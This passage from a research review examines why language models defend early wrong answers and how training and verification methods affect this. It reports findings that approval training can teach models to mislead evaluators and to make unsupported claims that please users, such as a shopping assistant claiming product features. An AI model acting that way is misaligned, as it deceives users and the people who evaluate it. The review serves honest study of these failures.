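In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 88.6% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

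They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and changed the prompt from an answer-first to a reasoning-first format. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the text again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. Either the newer model or the reasoning-first format must have caused this. They didn't test the two separately, so we can't isolate the effect of the format, which is what matters for early commitment.

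The critique covers only one of the three experiments in any depth and includes no repeat of the human study. In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that the flawed reward was part of the design, because busy raters can't check long documents either. They also say that many developers shorten texts in training.

The critics are right that we can't tell from these numbers how often ordinary approval training has this effect, but the flawed setup resembles the conditions in which snowballing arises. The model had to give an answer it couldn't work out, and the reward model couldn't check it. Because the choice of letter was almost fixed, training could do little except improve the model's defence of it. The experiment shows that approval training can have this effect under those conditions, though the effect may disappear under better ones.

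### Claims that part from beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with its separately measured beliefs before and after approval training. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. Their model, Llama-3-8B, acted as a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. Approval training rewarded it for the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

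| What the assistant's information said | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate the model's belief *p* that a statement was true, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question and read the probability of the answer. They then correlated *p* with the model's actual claim *y*, which was 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and defined a Bullshit Index:

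BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|.

The index, which is near 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated, rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The separate-question test checks for the same kind of gap between belief and claim.

Part of the rise may come from a strong general lean towards "yes". If the three conditions had equal weight, the trained assistant claimed the feature about 83% of the time overall, up from 40%. A correlation tends to shrink when almost every claim is the same, and that would push the index up. The false claims in this experiment were also the assistant's main answers, not support for an earlier mistake.

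The size of the effect depended heavily on the setting. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shopping test but by about 9.4% on a broader benchmark of 2,400 scenarios. A reward for pleasing a shopper is an unusually direct incentive to report good news.

### Grading that rewards a guess

A model can learn to guess without any human approval. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an admission of doubt earns none. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer cost a point, a guess would earn

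*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. Because developers want high benchmark scores, they tend to favour models that guess.

Right-or-wrong grading helps to explain why models give answers they cannot support, but it explains less about why they defend them. A model earns a point for replacing a wrong answer with a correct one, provided that the grader reads the final answer, but nothing for withdrawing the answer and admitting doubt. The grading usually ignores the supporting claims, so it neither rewards nor discourages false ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also notes that training for approval reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

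### Changes that begin before approval training

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations before they use any ratings, and those demonstrations may be enough to produce snowballing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, separated the stages using Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the model after each one. They asked 22,267 factual questions and looked for answers that the model had given with an average probability of at least 95% per token:

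| Stage of training | Near-certain but wrong | Near-certain and right | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 63 | 6.49% of questions | 4% |
| Demonstrations | 258 | 13.25% | 8% |
| Preferences | 621 | 21.29% | 12% |
| Checkable answers | 852 | 24.62% | 13% |

The paper emphasizes the number of confident errors, which grew more than thirteenfold. Near-certain right answers also became almost four times as common, so the chance that a near-certain answer was wrong rose less, roughly tripling (last column, calculated from the published rates). The exact multiple is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 38 confident errors for the same base model.

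Training on demonstrations alone quadrupled the number of confident errors. The preference stage then added 363 more, the largest absolute increase. Preference training therefore seems to strengthen a change that is already under way. The first token of the model's replies also became more predictable at every stage. But the answers were only about three tokens long, which left no room for the model to justify an early mistake.

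The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. If Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(βΔ),

where σ converts a number to a probability and β sets the strength of the training. The loss keeps falling however large Δ becomes, so the training never stops pushing the two replies apart. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same pairs eight times over, its confident errors reached 2,409. A version with a cap on Δ made 1,559. After a single pass, however, the cap prevented only 39 of 1,630 errors, so this mechanism matters mainly when developers train for too long.

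*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that released instruction-tuned models also commit early on short factual questions, beginning the answer with their first token. As these models get larger, more of their errors are cases in which the right answer had at least 20% of the probability but the model gave a different one. Many such models have had approval training as well as training on demonstrations, so this result can't separate the effects of the two.

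Other evidence points to demonstrations, since Tsui improved a model's self-correction by fine-tuning it on examples with more corrections, without any ratings. Armstrong's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is less helpful because its results were mixed.

### Reasoning written backward from the answer

Models can learn post-hoc reasoning directly from training data. Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they can give both to one model, ask it to write the reasoning, and train a second model on the result. As Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, the first model writes reasoning *R* while it can see both the question *Q* and the answer *A*, so its text follows *P*(*R* | *Q*, *A*). The second model has to reason from the question alone, so it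 needs *P*(*R* | *Q*), but it has learned from confident, direct reasoning written by a model that already knew the answer.

The researchers measured how much the answer steered the writing. At each token, they compared the model's uncertainty *H* about what came next with and without the answer in view, then averaged over all *n* tokens:

(1/*n*) Σ [*H*(next token | *Q*, text so far) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, text so far)].

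Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end made the reasoning depend more on the answer, according to the measure above, even though it contained fewer words from the answer and so looked more independent. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

A better method was to outline abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill them in. Models trained with a refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer.

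Data of this kind could teach a model to defend an early answer even without an approval signal. Whether it does is unknown, because Peng and colleagues measured the trained models' performance but not whether their claims in support of wrong answers were true. Such data can also help, since the models that Sin and colleagues trained on explanations of known answers mostly became more accurate.

### Training that teaches models to give way

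Models often back down when users object, so approval training does not simply make them stubborn. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of flawed replies that flatter them or sound assertive. A reward based on approval can therefore favour answering firmly at first and giving in quickly later. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in the same model.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, looked at both sides of giving way. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions and then faced an objection that gave no reason. The objections led them to abandon right answers and to repair wrong ones. Whether this helps overall follows from simple counting. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, abandons a fraction *c* of its right answers and repairs a fraction *f* of its wrong ones. The objections raise its accuracy only if

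(1 − *a*)*f* > *ac*.

For revision to raise the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time, the model must correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Lee found that the overall result depended on how long the models' replies could be. Where steering made models abandon fewer right answers, it also made them correct fewer wrong ones.

That last result makes it harder to say that approval training pushes in one direction. Training that makes a model less willing to drop right answers may also make it less willing to drop wrong ones. The result doesn't rule out the original argument, which concerns a single reply without objections. Lee did not compare models from before and after approval training, so the source of either habit is still unknown.

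### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers. A model can still earn the full reward if it makes a mistake and then corrects it, so this training should encourage self-correction. Tsui found only small blind spots in reasoning models, which is consistent with this.

On factual questions, training can reinforce a false statement even when the model's reasoning later retracts it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a reply whose reasoning includes the suggestion that Mount Everest is in Arizona, followed by a retraction and a correct final answer. The training method compares several replies to the same question and makes the text of the better ones more probable, including the remark about Arizona.

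The researchers tracked such false claims in six open models. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and recorded how often the model picked the falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded it. The score for a claim was

average rate of picking it afterwards − rate just before.

The average was 4.83 points for claims in rewarded replies and 0.17 for claims about questions the models had not trained on. Retracting a claim hardly helped, since the average for retracted claims was only 0.08 points lower than for the rest. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when asked about a rewarded falsehood.

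This makes snowballing harder to measure. If a model learns its own false claim during training, it will accept the claim in the separate-question test, and the claim will no longer count as snowballed. The snowballing rate would then fall because the model had become less truthful. An increase of about five points in a multiple-choice test is modest, but between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, so the models had many false claims to learn.

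Other findings on facts are mixed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found many more false answers on three tests after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. According to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), using only one of these methods makes the problem worse, while using both in sequence reduces it. That paper also lists repeating flawed reasoning as a typical fault of the models that hallucinate. Confident errors also rose during the stage of Tülu 3's training that used checkable answers. A model that learns to backtrack on maths problems evidently won't always be cautious about facts.

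### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have measured snowballing in the same model before and after approval training. The Tülu 3 models from each training stage are public, so researchers could run a first test without training a new model.

Every version of the model would receive the same questions, and the researchers would start each reply with the same wrong answer, such as "No" when the question is whether a prime number is prime. The versions differ in accuracy, so if each made its own mistakes, a change in the snowballing rate might only reflect which questions it got wrong. The version that had only been pre-trained would need a few worked examples in its prompt, since it wouldn't have learned to hold a conversation.

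Each version would then finish the reply. A judge could sort the replies using the categories in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which separate maintaining a claim, retracting it, and correcting it with a replacement. Adding detail to the original claim counts as maintaining it, so the categories cover snowballing well. The researchers should also supply correct openings, because otherwise a model that retracts every claim would appear honest.

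Next comes the separate-question test. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) already uses something similar, collecting wrong answers that a model contradicts when questioned separately and measuring how many of them it retracts. The new experiment would put each supporting claim to the version that wrote it, mixed with true claims of similar difficulty. Two figures would matter most:

snowballed share = replies with a false supporting claim that the model rejects / all replies with a forced wrong opening

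discrimination = *P*(reject | false claim) − *P*(reject | true claim).

If approval training makes models defend their early answers more, the snowballed share should rise between the demonstration and preference stages while discrimination stays about the same. A rise mainly from the demonstration stage would support the rival explanation. If discrimination changes too, the versions differ in what they can recognise as false, and the snowballed share alone would be misleading. With 1,500 questions for each version, the standard error of the difference between two shares near 50% would be at most about 1.8 percentage points if the questions were independent, so a fairly small effect would be detectable.

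Forcing a model to open with an answer doesn't show how often it would choose to do so. Approval training might make early commitment more common without changing what follows it. Researchers should therefore also let each version of the model reply freely, count how often it answers before reasoning, and repeat the test on the mistakes it makes in those replies.

A second experiment could test the last step of the argument. Researchers would take the model after the demonstration stage and train two copies of it on pairs of replies that begin with the same wrong answer. One copy would learn to prefer the reply that defends the answer, and the other would learn to prefer the reply that corrects it. Comparing the copies on new questions would show how strongly such a preference affects snowballing. Researchers would then need real preference data to find out which kind of reply raters actually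 prefer.

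## Methods that interrupt the chain

Developers can intervene before a model commits to an answer, while it is justifying the answer, or after the reply is complete. Raising the temperature barely changed the error and snowballing rates in the 2023 test.

### Before the answer

Reasoning before answering prevents many wrong answers to multi-step questions, but it helps less with recall questions. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) added "Let's think step by step" to questions that ask for a list, such as a list of politicians born in Boston. The share of correct names in Llama 2 70B's lists fell from 12% to 8%.

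The reasoning can also contain false claims. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 maths problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if that step misstated a fact, wrote a question about the fact. The researchers then put that question to the small model on its own. In nearly 70% of the replies with an error, the small model had misstated a fact that it got right when asked separately.

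That share depends on the judge. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, such errors occurred in 22.76% of all replies, or 68% of the faulty ones. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they occurred in 59% of the faulty replies. Some of these errors may be random slips. A model that gets a fact right nine times out of ten will usually get it right on a second attempt, regardless of the surrounding text. Many of the errors occur in the middle of a calculation, so they don't necessarily support an earlier wrong answer.

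To reduce such errors, Hu and colleagues modified group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training reasoning models. In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and solution *i* with reward *R*ᵢ receives the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so training can reinforce the retracted falsehoods that Atmakuru and Goyal found.

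In the modified version, the model being trained compares each step with the other solutions to the same problem. For solution *j*, the score *s*ⱼ is +1 if that solution supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The step's consistency is

*r* = Σ αⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where αⱼ is 0.8 if solution *j* reached the right answer and 0.2 if it didn't. If four correct solutions support a step, a fifth is neutral and two wrong ones contradict it, then *r* is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.8. The software works out how many standard deviations *z* this is above the average for the steps in that solution. It then multiplies the step's advantage by 1 + 0.05*z* if the advantage is positive, or by 1 − 0.05*z* if it is negative, and keeps the multiplier between 0.8 and 1.2. A step two standard deviations above average therefore gets 10% more credit in a good solution and 10% less blame in a bad one.

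This can work without outside facts only if the model usually gets the fact right. If most of its solutions repeat the same falsehood, training will reinforce it. The comparisons are also imperfect, since GPT-4.1 rejected about a quarter of the contradictions that Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged.

After training, errors about known facts fell from 22.76% to 16.90% of replies, but this comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have produced part of the improvement. Across seven maths and hallucination tests, the average score was 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than with the next-best method. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more than half of the 1.8-point lead over the next-best method comes from two extra problems solved in a 30-problem competition. Training took 43% to 46% longer than with ordinary GRPO.

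### During the justification

A model can still withdraw a wrong answer after giving it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* measured how often three small models do this. Each model continued a reply that already contained one of its own earlier answers, such as "Hillary Clinton" for a politician born in New York City. The study used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about them separately. Llama-3.1-8B withdrew 26% of its wrong answers to questions asking for a politician born in a given city, the best result of the three. Olmo2-7B withdrew only 1.5% of its wrong answers to questions about celebrities' children.

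The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish true from false answers to unrelated questions. When applied at the end of the models' own answers, it was better at predicting whether the models would retract an answer than whether the answer was true. The models apparently treated many false answers as true while writing them, although they would reject the same answers in a new conversation. Steering the activations towards "true" almost eliminated retractions. Steering them towards "false" made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, including many correct ones, so this intervention, like Armstrong's removal of a direction, affects more than mistakes.

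Fine-tuning was more selective. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples that followed right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". On questions like the one about New York politicians, it then withdrew 85% of its wrong answers. But the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. About half the test answers were right, so these figures imply that it withdrew roughly 24% of its right answers after training, up from 3%. Applied to a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the rates give:

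| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withdrawn, out of 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Right answers withdrawn, out of 80 | 2 | 19 |

The fine-tuned model would withdraw more right answers than wrong ones. On the celebrity questions, though, fine-tuning increased both the share of wrong answers withdrawn and the share of retractions that were justified, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

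### Training a model to backtrack

Retracting a wrong answer only helps fully if the model then finds a better one. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples that contain a wrong solution, an apology and then the right solution. Ye and colleagues later showed that training on corrected mistakes could work, but *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that such results came from models with only 124 million parameters.

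*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) introduced a special backtrack token. A training example contains the correct beginning of a solution, a wrong step and then this token. Part of the training loss teaches the model to predict the token after a wrong step. When the trained model solves new problems, its backtracking guides a search through possible solutions.

In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their examples from real mistakes by models. As a model works through a logic problem, a language model translates the premises and conclusion of each step into formal logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. If not, the conclusion follows. The step's score depends on this check and on whether the premises come from the problem or are acceptable common knowledge. If the score is too low, the software discards the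 step and has the model try again with a short note on what failed.

The researchers turned about 6,000 of these records into training examples, each with a failed step, a backtrack token and a verified continuation. The table shows averages over eight tests for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column weights each correct answer by the share of its steps that the solver verified:

| | Correct answers | Correct answers weighted by verified steps |
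|---|---|---|
| Solver checks each step, no fine-tuning | 56.81% | 47.17% |
| Fine-tuned to backtrack, no solver | 68.08% | 39.24% |

The fine-tuned model gave more correct answers, but the reasoning was sounder with the solver. As a control, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar data without the backtracking, and this version had a larger share of unverified steps on every test. The comparison covers only the measures based on verified steps, so the fine-tuned model's extra correct answers may come partly from practice on similar problems.

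Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also make a model backtrack less. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), fine-tuning lowered the backtracking frequency on failed attempts from 31.4 to 19.9. Tsui's examples were full of corrections and had improved self-correction, so the content of the demonstrations probably matters a lot. Reinforcement learning on the physics problems left the overall backtracking frequency almost unchanged.

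Giving a model the option to go back may not be enough. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. Several weaker models did so often and solved more puzzles, while stronger ones such as GPT-OSS 120B rarely did. The paper attributes this difference to approval training and instruction tuning, but it compares different models rather than the same model before and after such training.

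*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the leading answer at each internal step of a model that reasons without writing words. In 32% of cases, the model kept one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The model had no written answer to justify, but we can't tell whether this made switching easier without a matched model that writes its reasoning.

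### Replacing the first false statement

Another approach is to correct the first error and let the model continue from there. *From Architecture to Output* did this with 111 replies in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of replies with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the correct one. Among the 97 replies that could be compared, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model made fewer later errors because the inserted fact was true. The researchers had also selected replies in which later claims built on the error, so almost any new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors.

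### After the answer

The separate-question test can be used to correct a reply as well as to study it. In Chain-of-Verification, Dhuliawala and colleagues had the same model carry out four steps:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Revise the draft in light of the answers.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tests several ways to have a model check its draft by writing and answering questions about it. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its context. In the *two-step* version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. In the *factored* version, each question has its own prompt, so the model can't see the other answers either.

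The model was Llama 65B, an open model without instruction tuning. The first two rows of the table give the share of listed items that were correct. The third gives an F1 score, which combines the share of answers that were correct with the share of correct answers found, and the last gives the share of supported facts:

| | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
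| Items in a Wikipedia category | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft improved the result every time. Because the model and the original questions stay the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that a model's own earlier text interferes with its checking. The comparison between the joint and two-step versions best isolates the draft's influence, since the factored version also hides the other answers. The evidence is still limited. The first row covers 56 questions, and the two-step version produced roughly 17 fewer wrong names in total than the joint version. In the second row, the published counts of right and wrong items don't match the percentages for the two-step and factored versions.

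The wording of the questions also mattered. With the factored version, 22% of the items in the category lists were correct when the model wrote open questions, and 19% when it wrote yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. GPT-4o, in contrast, has tended to answer "no". An open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" avoids both problems because it doesn't propose an answer.

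For the biographies, the researchers also had the model compare each answer with the draft, in a separate prompt for each question, and mark any inconsistency. The share of supported facts then rose from 63.7% to 71.4%, a larger gain than hiding the draft had produced. Evidently, a model can answer a separate question correctly and still not use that answer when revising.

### Checking the claim about John P. Hale

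GPT-4's reply to Zhang and colleagues about John P. Hale, the New Hampshire senator it linked to the University of Pennsylvania, shows how this works in practice. The first step is to split the reply into claims and ask about each one alone:

| Claim in the reply | Question asked alone | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hale was a senator for New Hampshire | Did he represent the state? | Yes, from 1847 to 1853 and from 1855 to 1865 |
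| His alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania | Was this his alma mater? | No, it was Bowdoin College |
| He attended Pennsylvania's law school | Not asked | None |

The first claim can stay, but the second must be removed. The third still needs to be checked with a question such as "Where did John P. Hale study law?", because a law degree from Pennsylvania might justify the original "yes".

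Suppose GPT-4 answered that Hale had not studied at Pennsylvania. Hale would no longer support the "yes", but the answer wouldn't necessarily be "no", because another senator might fit, just as rejecting one factorization doesn't prove that a number is prime. To revise its answer carefully, the model would have to remove Hale and either check other senators or report that it had found no example. A model that switched to "no" without checking further would be right on every senator question in the 2023 test, but only because none of those questions has a matching senator.

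### Moving the review to a fresh session

Checking claims one by one takes a lot of work, so users may prefer to paste the whole text into a new conversation and ask for a review. Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as working days.

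Claude then reviewed each piece under four conditions, with three runs of each. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found:

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
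| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The second same-session review controls for the possibility that reviewing twice is what helps. A fresh session did better than this second review (*p* = 0.004 after averaging the runs). The fresh session also did better than a single same-session review (*p* = 0.26) and a fresh session that included the original request (*p* = 0.057), but both of these differences could be chance.

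The paper's first version reported an advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first run. Song later found that 92% of the findings recorded for one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run because nobody could confirm that the findings were unedited. The remaining advantage did not appear in the third run, where the second same-session review scored 23.9% and the fresh session 23.7%. Claude wrote the same-session reviews in Korean and the fresh-session reviews in English, so the conditions also differed in language.

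The results are weaker than those for Chain-of-Verification, perhaps because the reviewer still sees the whole text. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation, but a false justification remains next to the answer it supports. The planted errors weren't designed to support one another, so the experiment doesn't measure how well this kind of review catches snowballed claims.

### When checking fails

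A model can't reliably correct what it doesn't know. In *From Architecture to Output*, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when each was asked again separately. GPT-4 likewise repeated its false claim about Willis Smith's education, so a separate check would have appeared to confirm it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this risk in specialised fields such as engineering. Looking up sources can help: in Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests on biographies, the search-based service PerplexityAI was more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts, although less accurate on common ones.

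Checking also takes more model calls. With *n* questions, the version that compares each answer with the draft needs one call for the draft, one for the questions, *n* for the answers, *n* for the comparisons and one for the revision, or 2*n* + 3 in total. A reply with 12 claims to check would take 27 calls instead of one. Many of them can run at the same time, so the waiting time increases less than the number of calls. A review in a fresh session needs only one extra session.

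Checks can also remove correct information. On the questions about professions and birthplaces, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the published averages gives about 7.3 wrong and 9.3 right facts per draft, and 3.5 wrong and 8.8 right after the version with comparisons.

Formally checking every step can still lower a model's accuracy. When *LogicTrack* applied its solver to GPT-4o-mini on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. A step can follow from its stated premises without helping the model choose the right answer.
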